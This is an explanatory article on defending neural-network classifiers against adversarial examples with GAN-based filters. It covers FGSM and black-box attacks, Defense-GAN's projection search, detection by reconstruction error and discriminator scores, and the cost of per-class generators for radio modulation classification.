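# Filtering adversarial inputs with GANs, and what it costs to train one generator per class

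## Adversarial inputs, GANs and the idea of a filter before the classifier

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as a photograph to "stop sign" or "yield sign", or a radio signal to one of several transmission schemes. Most modern classifiers are neural networks, and a small, deliberate change to an input can often make them give the wrong answer. The altered input is called an adversarial example. Some of the many proposed defences leave the classifier unchanged and put an input filter in front of it to clean or reject inputs before classification. One family of filters uses a generative adversarial network (GAN), a pair of neural networks trained together on clean samples to model ordinary data. The simplest GAN filter uses one GAN for all classes. A design for radio signals uses one per class, so it has several times as many networks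 to train, store and run.

### How an attacker alters an input

A neural network receives its input as a list of numbers, x. The attacker adds a second list of the same length, δ, and the adversarial example is the sum x + δ. The attack succeeds if the classifier gets x + δ wrong and δ stays within a bound. Without the bound, an attacker could swap the stop sign for a picture of a yield sign, and the classifier would be right to change its answer. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing defences, defines the bound as a small maximum distance, ε, between the original input and the altered one.

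*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) lists three widely used measures of distance: how many of the numbers changed (L0), the ordinary straight-line distance (L2), and the largest change to any single number (L∞). An L∞ bound is generous to the attacker, who may change every number in the input at once, each by up to ε.

The simplest attack under this bound is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy introduced in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). It needs the classifier's loss J, a number that is large when the classifier's output is far from the true label y. The gradient of J with respect to the input gives, for each number in x, the direction in which a change would raise the loss. FGSM keeps only the signs of the gradient and moves every number by ε in the direction that raises the loss:

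x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here θ stands for the classifier's parameters. The whole attack takes one gradient computation and one step.

A toy classifier takes four input numbers, multiplies them by the weights (1, −2, 3, −1) and adds up the results. It outputs "class A" if the total is above zero. For x = (0.6, 0.2, 0.1, 0.3), the total is 0.6 − 0.4 + 0.3 − 0.3 = 0.2, so it correctly outputs class A. With ε = 0.05, FGSM lowers the numbers that have positive weights and raises the others, which gives (0.55, 0.25, 0.05, 0.35). The total becomes 0.55 − 0.50 + 0.15 − 0.35 = −0.15, so the classifier no longer outputs class A. Each number changed by only 0.05, but all four changes lowered the total, by 0.35 altogether.

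Longer inputs make the attack easier. The total shifts by ε times the average size of the weights times the number of inputs, so with 256 inputs (the size of a common radio sample) and the same average weight, an ε of 0.001 lowers it by about 0.45. Goodfellow and colleagues attribute the vulnerability of neural networks to this near-linear behaviour. Random noise of the same size does much less harm, because its pushes mostly cancel out. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, FGSM with ε = 0.25 raised the error rate of a simple classifier to 99.9%, although people can still read the digits.

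Two stronger attacks are common. Projected gradient descent (PGD), as described by Mądry, Makelov and colleagues in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), takes many small FGSM steps and, after each one, moves the result back inside the bound if it falls outside. The Carlini-Wagner attack searches for the smallest δ that causes the error. FGSM was designed for speed, as Carlini and Wagner point out, so resisting FGSM alone is weak evidence that a defence works.

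### What the attacker knows

All of these attacks use gradients, so a black-box attacker, who doesn't have the classifier's parameters, needs a stand-in model. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) sent a small set of typical inputs to the target classifier and recorded its answers. They trained a substitute model on those answers, used it to choose more inputs to send, and repeated the cycle. Then they computed adversarial examples on the substitute and sent those to the target. A commercial image classifier run by the company MetaMind misclassified 84.24% of them. The method works because adversarial examples tend to transfer between models. Two models with similar boundaries between classes make similar mistakes.

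A white-box attacker has access to the classifier's architecture and parameters, but definitions differ on whether this access extends to a filter placed in front of the classifier. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) defines a white-box attack as one with complete access to the target model, without mentioning defences. *Defense-GAN* (Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa, 2018), which introduced a well-known GAN filter for images, includes the details of any defence. The difference is large in practice because an attacker with white-box access to the classifier alone computes δ without accounting for the filter, which then has a good chance of disturbing it. An adaptive attacker knows about the filter and designs δ to survive it.

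Carlini and colleagues argue that only tests against adaptive attackers count as real evidence. They appeal to Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule in cryptography that designers should assume the enemy knows how the system works and keep secret only something small and replaceable, such as a key. The filter's design therefore can't count as a secret, though random numbers it draws afresh for each input can. They consider resistance to an attacker who is unaware of the defence a bare minimum, which doesn't show whether the defence will withstand later attacks. Much of the early evidence for GAN filters comes from tests closer to that minimum than to the adaptive standard.

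Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered inputs that a defended classifier labels correctly, and robust accuracy is the share it labels correctly under a stated attack. A robust accuracy figure means little unless it is reported with the attack used, the limit on how much the attack can change an input, and what the attacker knows. Even then, the figure is only an upper bound on accuracy under attack, because a better attack may lower it.

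### Generative adversarial networks

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues introduced GANs in *Generative Adversarial Nets* (2014). The word "adversarial" refers here to a contest between two networks during training and has no direct connection with adversarial examples. One network, the generator G, takes a latent vector z, a short list of random numbers, and turns it into a sample in the format of the data, such as an image. The other, the discriminator D, takes a sample and outputs a number between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that the sample is real. The inventors compare the pair to counterfeiters and police. Both networks train on the same quantity, which D's updates push up and G's updates push down:

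min over G, max over D of: E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

E means an average, over real samples x in the first term and over random latent vectors z in the second. The first term is high when D scores real samples near 1, and the second is high when D scores generated ones near 0. Training alternates between one or more updates to D and one update to G. In theory, with networks of unlimited capacity, training ends when generated samples follow the same distribution as the data. D's best output is then ½ for every sample, and the quantity equals log ½ + log ½, or about −1.39.

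A filter usually relies on the GAN's generator, and in particular on its range, the set of all outputs it can produce from any latent vector. If all the training data were clean, everything in the range should look like clean data. Samangouei and colleagues therefore expect a legitimate input to lie close to some point in the range and an adversarial one to lie further away, so replacing an input with its nearest generator output should remove much of the perturbation δ. This is reasonable, but ideal conditions support only the expectation about legitimate inputs, which a perfect generator can reproduce almost exactly. The training loss does not ensure that the classifier labels every point in the range correctly.

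Real GANs can also suffer from mode collapse, in which the generator produces only some of the kinds of data in its training set. Goodfellow and colleagues warned of this in the original GAN paper, where they called it "the Helvetica scenario" and described it as too many latent vectors leading to the same output. If a generator never produces one of the classes, a clean input from that class has no close match in the generator's range. The filter then replaces the input with something from a neighbouring class, which causes a misclassification.

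Shtaiwi, El Ouadrhiri and colleagues wanted a single generator for four types of radio signal, but it sometimes produced only three, a failure known as mode collapse. They therefore trained a separate GAN for each type, as they report in *Mixture GAN For Modulation Classification Resiliency Against Adversarial Attacks* (2022). Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou had already proposed another remedy in *Wasserstein GAN* (2017). They replaced the original GAN loss with an estimate of the earth-mover distance, the least work needed to reshape one distribution into the other, and found that training became steadier and mode collapse much rarer. Samangouei and colleagues use this variant in their image filter, while Shtaiwi and colleagues keep the original loss.

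### Radio signals as inputs

A transmitter sends bits by varying a radio wave, and its modulation is the scheme it uses to vary the wave. BPSK, the simplest scheme in the mixture-GAN work, shifts the wave between two phases, so each symbol carries one bit. QPSK uses four phases, 8PSK uses eight, and 16QAM uses sixteen combinations of phase and amplitude. Automatic modulation classification (AMC) means recognising the scheme from the received signal alone. In *Countermeasures Against Adversarial Examples in Radio Signal Classification*, Zhang, Lambotharan and colleagues (2024) mention civilian uses, such as links that adapt their modulation to changing conditions without using bandwidth to announce it, and military ones, where a listener must identify an opponent's modulation before decoding the signal.

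The receiver records two numbers at each instant, the in-phase component I and the quadrature component Q, which together determine the wave's amplitude and phase. A recording of L instants forms a table with two rows and L columns, which a neural network can process much like an image. RML2016.10a, a widely used public dataset, has 220,000 samples covering 11 modulation types. Its L is 128, so each sample contains 256 numbers. The later RadioML2018.01A has 24 types, according to *CorteXforge* (2026), which describes a tool for recording such datasets on real radios. A defence with one generator per class would therefore need 24 GANs for RadioML2018.01A, compared with 11 for RML2016.10a.

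Noise is part of every received signal, and the channel distorts the wave as well. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) compares the power of the signal with that of the noise on a logarithmic scale, in decibels:

SNR = 10 · log₁₀(signal power / noise power)

At 0 dB the signal and the noise are equally strong. RML2016.10a runs from −20 dB, where the noise is a hundred times as strong as the signal, up to 18 dB, where the signal is about 63 times as strong as the noise. Shtaiwi and colleagues list 30 dB for their simulations, which makes the signal 1,000 times as strong as the noise and is cleaner than any setting in that dataset. With no attack, their classifier was right about 99% of the time on the four types.

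People don't judge radio signals by eye as they do photographs, so imperceptibility needs a different measure. Zhang and colleagues treat δ as imperceptible when its power is lower than that of the noise. They describe a civilian case, in which a jammer near the link could transmit δ over the air, and a military case, in which the sender can add δ to its own signal to confuse an eavesdropper. The military case is harder for the defender because the sender knows x exactly and has no trouble with timing. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep-Learning Based Radio Signal Classification* (2018) had already demonstrated white-box and black-box attacks on AMC. Researchers continue to propose filters, including the one in *A JiT-Based Denoising Defense Method Against Adversarial Examples* (2026).

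### What the builder of a filter has to decide

The main alternative to a filter is adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples to the classifier's training data. Mądry and colleagues treat it as a min-max problem, in which an inner search finds the most damaging δ within the bound and training adjusts the classifier to withstand it. All of this extra computation happens before deployment, and the builder must be able to retrain the classifier, whereas a filter works with a finished classifier but adds computation to every input. *Explainable Deep Learning Based Adversarial Defense for Automatic Modulation Classification* (2025), by Dong, Wang and colleagues, combines elements of both approaches by detecting attacks and then fine-tuning the classifier on adversarial data.

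The designer of a filter must first choose between purifying inputs and rejecting them. Purification replaces the input with a cleaned version, so the classifier always gives an answer. With rejection, the system doesn't classify inputs that look manipulated. Rejection may suit an eavesdropper, who avoids the effort of decoding a signal with the wrong scheme, but a receiver in the middle of a call needs an answer.

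A filter can clean an input by search or in a single pass. The search, or projection, adjusts the latent vector over L gradient-descent steps to find the generator output closest to the input (radio papers also use L for signal length). It usually starts again from several random points (R restarts), because a single run can get stuck at a poor match. With 100 steps and 10 restarts, one input requires 1,000 forward and backward passes through the generator. The single-pass method uses a network that maps the input straight to a cleaned version. This is far quicker, but the network has to be trained for the job, often on examples of particular attacks.

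Filters also differ in how many generators they use. A single generator can cover everything, and a conditional generator, which takes the class label as an extra input, also covers all classes with one network. Other designs use a separate generator to undo each kind of attack or to produce each class. If the filter has to search every per-class generator, the 1,000 passes become 4,000 for four modulation types and 24,000 for the 24 in RadioML2018.01A. Parallel hardware can reduce the delay, but not the amount of computation.

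Whether a filter with one generator per class is practical depends on where it runs. A server with a large graphics card can hold many generators in memory. A small radio receiver may not have room for them, and sending raw samples to a server instead adds delay and network traffic. In the recordings that *CorteXforge* describes, the receiver takes 16.667 million samples a second, so a stretch of 1,024 arrives in about 61 microseconds. A receiver need not classify every stretch, because transmitters usually keep the same modulation for a while, but a great many would still arrive before a search of several thousand passes produced its first answer.

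## Cleaning an input by finding the nearest generator output

Defense-GAN, which Samangouei and colleagues presented at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2018, cleans an image by searching for the nearest generator output. It uses one generator, trained only on clean images, and assumes nothing about the attack. Later attacks got past it, so its accuracy figures are weak evidence of security. But they show in detail how the projection behaves under different settings, which matters even more when searching one generator per class. *The Robust Manifold Defense* (Jalal, Ilyas and colleagues, 2017) describes nearly the same procedure, called Invert and Classify, mainly as a target for its own attack.

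### The algorithm

The builder first trains a Wasserstein GAN on the classifier's training images, without their labels. The generator G and the discriminator D compete over this quantity:

min over G, max over D of: E[D(x)] − E[D(G(z))]

D's output here is a score, not a probability. D's updates widen the gap between the average scores of real and generated images, and G's updates narrow it. D could widen the gap without limit by scaling up all its scores, so Samangouei and colleagues train with a penalty that keeps the slope of D's score close to 1. Their MNIST generator is small, with one fully connected layer and three convolutional layers, and they trained it on 50,000 images.

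After training, G's parameters stay fixed. When an input x arrives, the filter looks for the latent vector z that minimises the squared distance

||G(z) − x||²

which is the sum of the squared differences between the pixels of the generated image and those of the input. It draws a random z and then repeats this update L times, where η is the step size:

z ← z − η · ∇_z ||G(z) − x||²

The filter runs the search from R random starts, keeps the z whose output is closest to the input, and passes G(z) to the classifier. The remaining distance between G(z) and the input can also help detect an attack, but the basic filter doesn't use it.

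In the previous section's FGSM example, the attack changed (0.6, 0.2, 0.1, 0.3) into (0.55, 0.25, 0.05, 0.35), and the toy classifier's total fell from 0.2 to −0.15. Suppose that all clean data are multiples of the original input, and that a generator with a single latent number has learned G(z) = z · (0.6, 0.2, 0.1, 0.3). Starting from z = 0 with η = 0.5, the search moves to 0.49, then 0.735, then 0.8575, and converges to 0.98, halving the remaining gap at each step. The cleaned input is (0.588, 0.196, 0.098, 0.294). Its total is 0.196, so the classifier outputs class A again.

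The search doesn't return to z = 1, the original input, because a small part of the perturbation points in a direction that the generator can produce. The filter keeps this part, which makes up 2% of the perturbation's squared length, and removes the other 98%.

### Why the nearest output should be clean

The same reasoning applies to a real generator, although it is curved and the toy one is straight. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, and a generator with far fewer latent numbers can change its output in only a few independent directions at any point. An attacker who computes a perturbation from the classifier alone has no reason to align it with those directions, so most of the perturbation should fall outside them. This argument requires a short latent vector. With four latent numbers, the toy generator could copy the adversarial example exactly, and the filter would do nothing.

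For clean inputs, Samangouei and colleagues cite a theorem from their own earlier work on reconstructing images from compressed measurements. Kabkab, Samangouei and Chellappa (2018), in *Task-Aware Compressed Sensing with Generative Adversarial Networks*, proved that as the number of training steps t grows,

E over x of [ min over z of ||G_t(z) − x|| ] → 0

The average distance from a clean sample to the generator's nearest output approaches zero. With a good enough generator, the classifier should therefore lose almost no accuracy on clean images.

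The theorem assumes that both networks have enough capacity to represent the data, that the discriminator is trained to its optimum before every generator update, and that each generator update improves the training objective. The data must also come from a continuous distribution with bounded values, which is reasonable for pixels. Kabkab and colleagues concede that these conditions may be too strict in practice, since fully training the discriminator at every step may be numerically infeasible. Even if the conditions hold, the result is an average over clean samples and gives no guarantee for adversarial ones.

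The theorem also assumes the exact minimum over z, which gradient descent may not find. *Inverting Deep Generative models, One layer at a time* (2019) proves that deciding whether a four-layer network of a common type can produce a given output is NP-complete, and no known algorithm solves such problems efficiently in every case. This worst-case result rules out a general guarantee that a fast search will find the nearest output, though a trained generator may be much easier to search than the networks in the proof. Jalal and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, and their version of the procedure uses whatever gradient descent returns.

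### How many steps and how many starts

Samangouei and colleagues measured the effect of L with R fixed at 10. They attacked the images using black-box FGSM with ε = 0.3. The classifier that received the filtered images had been trained on generator reconstructions. Fashion-MNIST has the same format as MNIST but shows ten kinds of clothing instead of digits.

| Steps (L) | MNIST, no attack | MNIST, attacked | Fashion-MNIST, no attack | Fashion-MNIST, attacked |
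|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.927 | 0.796 | 0.804 | 0.404 |
| 50 | 0.957 | 0.852 | 0.868 | 0.441 |
| 100 | 0.973 | 0.895 | 0.910 | 0.481 |
| 200 | 0.986 | 0.921 | 0.915 | 0.512 |
| 400 | 0.987 | 0.933 | 0.949 | 0.513 |
| 800 | 0.993 | 0.932 | 0.959 | 0.552 |
| 1,600 | 0.996 | 0.908 | 0.964 | 0.534 |

More steps always improve accuracy on clean images. On attacked MNIST images, accuracy rises from 0.80 to 0.93 at 400 steps, then falls to 0.91 at 1,600. This drop is small, but it is several times larger than the spread between runs that Samangouei and colleagues report.

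This happens because the filter never has the clean image x, so it measures its error against the attacked image x + δ. Early steps match the large features, such as a digit's position and general shape. After that, much of the remaining difference is the perturbation itself, and further steps move the output towards it as far as the generator allows. Clean images have no perturbation to copy, so accuracy on them keeps rising.

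L therefore limits how faithfully the filter copies its input, and the builder has to choose it without knowing how strong the attacks will be. Samangouei and colleagues acknowledge that L and R are critical to the defence and may be hard to tune without knowledge of the attack. A builder who tunes L on clean data alone would pick 1,600, which is the worst of the table's MNIST settings with L greater than 100.

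The number of starts matters even more. With L = 100, accuracy on attacked MNIST images is 0.53 with one start, 0.67 with two, 0.82 with five, 0.90 with ten and 0.95 with twenty. On clean images it rises from 0.70 to 0.997 over the same range. The squared distance has many local minima over z, and the starting point determines which one a search reaches.

In the MNIST results, more restarts worked better than longer searches for the same amount of computation. Ten starts of 200 steps and twenty starts of 100 steps both take 2,000 steps, but accuracy under attack was 0.92 with ten starts and 0.95 with twenty. Restarts can also run in parallel, whereas the steps within each search must run in sequence.

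These settings don't carry over from one dataset to another. Salek, Mamun and Chowdhury (2024), in *AR-GAN*, used the same search to protect a classifier of American traffic signs. Accuracy rose with more starts at first and then fell, and their best result needed 2,250 steps from each of 20 starts, or 45,000 steps for one 32 × 32 image. They compared settings on the same test images they used for their final results, which probably overstates the accuracy of the setting they chose.

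### Training the classifier on originals or on reconstructions

A classifier behind this filter receives only generator outputs, so the builder may want to train it on them instead of the original images. In theory, this should make no difference if the generator is good enough. Samangouei and colleagues tried both options, and their MNIST results supported the theory. In each of eight pairings of a target classifier with an attacker's substitute, the two versions' accuracy under attack differed by no more than one percentage point.

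Fashion-MNIST is harder to reproduce, and there it mattered whether the classifier was trained on original images or reconstructions. With L = 100 and R = 10, a classifier trained on reconstructions got 91% of clean images right, against 82% for one trained on originals. With a single start, the figures were 84% and 56%. A classifier can evidently learn to classify imperfect reconstructions if it is trained on them. Under attack, however, the classifier trained on originals did better in five of the eight pairings.

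Training on reconstructions thus mainly recovers clean accuracy, but it requires retraining the classifier. It is also slow, because at L = 200 and R = 10, reconstructing 50,000 training images takes 100 million gradient steps before the classifier's training begins. Salek and colleagues first train a classifier on ordinary images and use it to pick the best of several generators. They retrain the classifier on that generator's reconstructions only if accuracy is still too low.

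### Weaker results on clothing, and the white-box figures

Under black-box FGSM with ε = 0.3, the filter kept accuracy between 0.88 and 0.94 on MNIST across the eight pairings, but only between 0.37 and 0.59 on Fashion-MNIST. Samangouei and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy on Fashion-MNIST to the size of the perturbation, which at this ε makes the clothes hard to recognise even for people. Their results at smaller ε partly support this explanation. With L = 400, accuracy on Fashion-MNIST fell from 88% at ε = 0.1 to 51% at ε = 0.3, while accuracy on MNIST fell from 99% to 93%.

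Large perturbations can't be the whole explanation, though. Two classifiers adversarially trained with the same ε kept 69% to 78% accuracy on equally distorted clothing images, so the images still held information that the filter lost. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because a network trained on FGSM noise can learn to recognise that noise. Adversarial training was also inconsistent, as a third classifier reached only 26% to 32%, well below its accuracy with the filter.

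In *MimicGAN*, Anirudh, Thiagarajan and colleagues (2019) later tested Defense-GAN on Fashion-MNIST with their own classifier and 500 test images. The classifier scored 91.5% on clean images without a filter. Under five attacks aimed at the classifier alone, its accuracy was below 12% in every case without Defense-GAN and between roughly 60% and 80% with it.

The white-box figures in the 2018 paper look far better. On MNIST with L = 200 and R = 10, four undefended classifiers had accuracies of 2% to 33% under FGSM and 3% to 14% under the Carlini-Wagner attack. With the filter, the same classifiers scored 96% to 99% under FGSM and 92% to 99% under Carlini-Wagner. In a test on photographs of faces, where the classifier labeled gender, accuracy was 91% to 93% under FGSM and 75% to 82% under Carlini-Wagner.

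But behind the filter, classifier A scored higher under white-box attacks than under black-box ones. On MNIST, it scored 91% to 93% under black-box FGSM and 98.8% under white-box FGSM, with the same ε, L and R. On Fashion-MNIST, it scored 48% to 59% in the black-box tests and 88% in the white-box test. White-box accuracy should never be the higher of the two, because an attacker with full access can always ignore that access and run the black-box attack. Without the filter, the order was as expected, and A scored 54% to 63% on MNIST under the black-box attack and 22% under the white-box attack.

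The most likely explanation is that the white-box attacks were not working properly. To compute a gradient through the whole system, the attacker has to trace the effect of each pixel through all L steps of the search. Samangouei and colleagues counted this difficulty as a strength of the design. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), a study of defences that defeat only standard gradient attacks, notes that in their results the Carlini-Wagner attack fooled the most vulnerable model only 30% of the time, even with no limit on how far it could change an image. An attack with no such limit should always succeed, and the study concludes that the gradients break down when traced through the search. Later attacks that avoided this problem were much more effective than those of 2018, and cut MNIST accuracy first to 55% and then to 3%.

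### Where the search goes wrong

The filter can also fail with no attacker present. When the search used one start and 100 steps, the classifier mislabeled 30% of clean MNIST digits after filtering. Some of these failures are blurred or half-formed shapes, which the search can return if it stops too early. Others are sharp images of the wrong class. The squared distance compares images pixel by pixel, so a 9 in the right place can be closer to a handwritten 4 than another 4 drawn two pixels to the left.

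*Precise Recovery of Latent Vectors from Generative Adversarial Networks* (2017) describes an experiment that tests the search separately from the quality of the generator. The researchers generated an image from a random latent vector, so a perfect match always existed, then tried to recover the vector by gradient descent from a random start. In the runs that failed, some of the latent numbers had stuck at −1 or 1, the ends of their permitted range. Replacing a stuck number with a new random value helped, but this doesn't help a search that settles in a poor local minimum away from those limits. Defense-GAN has a related weakness, according to *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. Even when the input is an exact output of the generator, the search can return a different image.

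Better starting points are an obvious remedy, but the evidence on how to choose them conflicts. Anirudh and colleagues start from the average of 1,000 generated images, which for their generators amounts to setting every latent number to zero. They found this faster than random starts and more consistent between runs. *UnGANable* (2022), a paper on protecting face photographs from manipulation by GANs, reports that the loss hardly changed when the search started from zero with its generators. The match was better when the starting point came from an encoder, a network trained to guess the latent vector from the image.

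A builder has to test this on the generator in question. The encoder can also be attacked. *UnGANable* protects a photograph by altering it slightly so that the encoder outputs values near zero and the search gets stuck. An attacker could use the same method to disable a filter that relies on an encoder for its starting points.

Small changes in the data can also make the search fail. On faces, Anirudh and colleagues found that projection error rose steeply when they rotated or rescaled images slightly beyond the range in the generator's training data. They also projected handwritten digits from USPS, a postal dataset, onto a generator trained on MNIST. A classifier trained on MNIST got 81.6% of the USPS digits right without projection and 61.7% after it. The search had replaced the USPS digits with MNIST-like ones, often of another class. A radio filter could have the same problem if it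 were trained on one channel and used on another.

Anirudh and colleagues propose fitting a second small network during the search to learn the distortion, so that the generator doesn't have to imitate it. Their method takes roughly twice as long per step, and its accuracy on attacked Fashion-MNIST images was a few percentage points higher than Defense-GAN's.

Even a carefully tuned search can lower accuracy on unaltered images. Salek and colleagues tested a traffic-sign classifier with only two classes, stop signs and speed limits. It classified 94.9% of unaltered images correctly with the GAN filter and 99.7% with JPEG compression, which filters by discarding fine detail. On a test set of about 312 images, that is roughly 16 errors versus one. JPEG also did better under every black-box attack they tried.

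The GAN filter did better only when the attacker had the classifier's parameters, for example scoring 91.7% against 58.5% under PGD. In those tests, the attacker knew the classifier but not the filter. If we take these figures at face value and weight all errors equally, the GAN filter gives more correct answers overall only when attackers alter more than about one input in eight.

CIFAR-10 is the hardest dataset in this literature. It consists of small colour photographs in ten classes, such as cats, dogs and ships. Each photograph has 3,072 numbers, about four times as many as an MNIST digit, and the content varies far more. Samangouei and colleagues reported no results on CIFAR-10. *Anomaly Detection of Adversarial Examples using Class-conditional Generative Adversarial Networks* (2021) reports results from rerunning Defense-GAN on Carlini-Wagner examples that the paper's own detector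 had caught. Accuracy after cleaning was about 92% on MNIST and 21% on CIFAR-10, where guessing would give 10%. People could not recognise the objects in the CIFAR-10 reconstructions.

The average squared error per pixel was slightly lower on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST, at about 0.010 against 0.013. A blur of roughly the right colours can have a low pixel error without showing what the object is. Builders who monitor only reconstruction error could therefore miss this failure, so they should also check the classifier's accuracy on reconstructions of clean inputs.

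Researchers later tried projection with larger generators, which produce much better images. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022) tests StyleGAN2, a generator capable of detailed faces, as a baseline. The baseline's search compared images by perceptual similarity instead of pixel distance, and the recovered faces hardly changed after 500 steps. The paper's own method replaces the GAN with a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise in stages. *MANI-Pure* (2025), another diffusion-based purifier, describes Defense-GAN in its review of earlier work as an example of how the field began.

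## Rejecting an input instead of cleaning it

A generator can't clean an input that it can't reproduce well, but the poor match suggests that the input is unusual. A rejecting filter turns evidence like this into a score and rejects any input whose score fails a threshold. A stricter threshold raises both the detection rate, which is the share of adversarial inputs rejected, and the false-alarm rate, which is the share of clean inputs rejected.

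### Distance from the generator's range

Defense-GAN's search already produces a usable score. Once the search has settled on its best latent vector z*, Samangouei and colleagues treat the input as an attack if

||G(z*) − x||² ≥ θ

where θ is the threshold. The toy generator in the previous section reproduces the original input exactly, so the error is zero. The attacked version leaves an error of 0.0098, and any positive threshold below that separates the two.

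A real generator leaves some error on clean inputs too. Samangouei and colleagues scored the MNIST and Fashion-MNIST test images and an FGSM version of each. Detection improved with longer searches and especially with more restarts, probably because a search that gets stuck leaves a large error on a clean image. When ε was very small, it was hard to catch attacks without many false alarms.

Some arithmetic shows why. FGSM changes each pixel by at most ε, so it adds at most about ε² to the average squared error per pixel. On MNIST with ε = 0.3 that is 0.09, several times the typical reconstruction error of about 0.013. Attacks on colour photographs often use ε = 8/255, which adds at most 0.001. The typical error on CIFAR-10 is about 0.010, ten times as much, so ordinary variation between photographs hides the perturbation. (These figures assume pixel values from 0 to 1.)

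*Invert and Defend* (Lin, Samangouei and colleagues, 2019) instead measures the distance between the classifier's activations for the input and for its reconstruction, taken just before the last layer. A perturbation that changes the classifier's answer has to change those activations, even if it hardly changes the pixels. The method also starts the search for a reconstruction from an encoder's guess. The results are reported as AUC, the probability that a random adversarial input is rated more suspicious than a random clean one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect detector gives 1.

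| Dataset | FGSM, Defense-GAN | FGSM, with encoder | Carlini-Wagner, Defense-GAN | Carlini-Wagner, with encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.988 | 0.999 | 0.966 | 0.988 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.956 | 0.993 | 0.775 | 0.854 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.652 | 0.813 | 0.682 | 0.837 |
| Faces | 0.875 | 0.904 | 0.734 | 0.776 |

These attacks targeted the classifier alone. FGSM used ε = 0.3 on the first two datasets and 8/255 on the others.

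Lin and colleagues argue that detection and cleaning make up for each other's failures. On Fashion-MNIST, the classifier was only 28% accurate on FGSM examples after the encoder version cleaned them, but detection was nearly perfect. Carlini-Wagner examples were harder to detect, but cleaning them restored accuracy to 87%. On CIFAR-10, however, neither worked well. Under FGSM, accuracy after cleaning was 60% and the detection AUC was 0.81.

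### The discriminator's score

A filter that relies on the generator doesn't use the discriminator after training. Santhanam and Grnarova (2018), in *Defending Against Adversarial Attacks by Leveraging an Entire GAN*, keep the discriminator and use its output D(x) as the score. Their method, Cowboy, rejects or cleans inputs that score low. Scoring an input takes one pass through the discriminator and no search.

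The paper's argument is that training raises the discriminator's output around real data, and that attacks move an input away from that data. But training doesn't guarantee low scores everywhere else. In the paper's own example with two clusters of points, the discriminator also gave high scores to regions that contained no data. In theory, a fully trained discriminator outputs ½ for all realistic samples, and nothing in the training fixes its output for adversarial ones, so the score has to be tested experimentally.

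Santhanam and Grnarova tried five attacks on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. The discriminator tended to score attacked images lower than real ones in every setting, and images from the most damaging attacks tended to score lowest. Some real CIFAR-10 photographs also scored low. The paper plots score distributions but doesn't report detection or false-alarm rates, so the results don't show how many attacks a usable threshold would catch.

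The threshold that Santhanam and Grnarova suggest is also weak. They propose generating attacks with any one method and using the attacks' average score. If the scores are spread evenly around that average, half of the attacks used to set the threshold will pass.

Cowboy's cleaning step adds the discriminator to the Defense-GAN search. It looks for the z that minimises

(1 / 2σ²) · ||G(z) − x||² − log D(G(z))

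The first term keeps the output close to the input, and the second penalises outputs that the discriminator scores as unrealistic. A larger σ gives more weight to realism. With 5,000 steps, Cowboy did at least as well as Defense-GAN in all 20 combinations of attack and dataset. The average gain was about 5 percentage points overall, 9 on CIFAR-10 and 2 on Fashion-MNIST.

The absolute results vary widely. On MNIST, cleaning raised accuracy from 2% to 81% under PGD but only from 2% to 15% under the basic iterative method. Both attacks repeat small FGSM steps, so the gap probably comes from their settings. Under one attack on Fashion-MNIST, cleaning lowered accuracy from 50% to 34%.

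### Checking the input against its predicted class

Suppose an attacker alters a handwritten 6 so that the classifier labels it as a 7. A GAN trained on all digits can only help check whether the image looks like a digit. The altered image does look like a digit, but not like a 7. Any successful attack creates this kind of mismatch, because its purpose is to make the classifier's label disagree with the image's content.

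*Anomaly Detection of Adversarial Examples using Class-conditional Generative Adversarial Networks*, by Wang, Miller and Kesidis, builds a detector on this idea. It uses an auxiliary-classifier GAN (AC-GAN), which has a conditional generator. The discriminator has two outputs: D(x), the probability that the input is real, and p(c|x), the probability that it belongs to class c. If the protected classifier predicts class ĉ, the detector can compute three scores:

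- realism, D(x)
- agreement with the prediction, p(ĉ|x)
- reconstruction error within the predicted class, the minimum over z of ||x − G(z, ĉ)||²

The discriminator version adds the logarithms of the first two scores and rejects the input if the sum is too low. The generator version uses only the third score. A combined version fits a bell-shaped distribution to all three scores on clean data and rejects inputs whose combination of scores is unlikely under that distribution.

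Wang and colleagues tested targeted attacks, in which the attacker picks which wrong class the classifier should output. They report the area under the curve of detection rate against false-alarm rate, for false-alarm rates up to 20%. Dividing that area by 0.2 gives the average detection rate over this range. Random guessing would average 10%. The table lists these averages for high-confidence Carlini-Wagner attacks and FGSM. Tiny-ImageNet is a set of small photographs in 200 classes, and f-AnoGAN is an earlier GAN detector that ignores the predicted class.

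| Detector | MNIST, CW | MNIST, FGSM | CIFAR-10, CW | CIFAR-10, FGSM | Tiny-ImageNet, CW | Tiny-ImageNet, FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f-AnoGAN | 49% | 44% | 29% | 28% | 29% | 33% |
| AC-GAN generator | 76% | 81% | 9% | 10% | – | – |
| AC-GAN discriminator | 96% | 93% | 94% | 91% | 77% | 75% |
| All three scores | 96% | 95% | 90% | 81% | – | – |

The class label helps only if the GAN can use it well. On CIFAR-10 the generator reproduces even clean photographs badly, so rejecting inputs by their reconstruction error works no better than guessing, even though the generator is given the predicted class. The discriminator can recognise a class without having to generate convincing images of it. It also takes about 20 microseconds per MNIST image, compared with 3 seconds for the generator's search.

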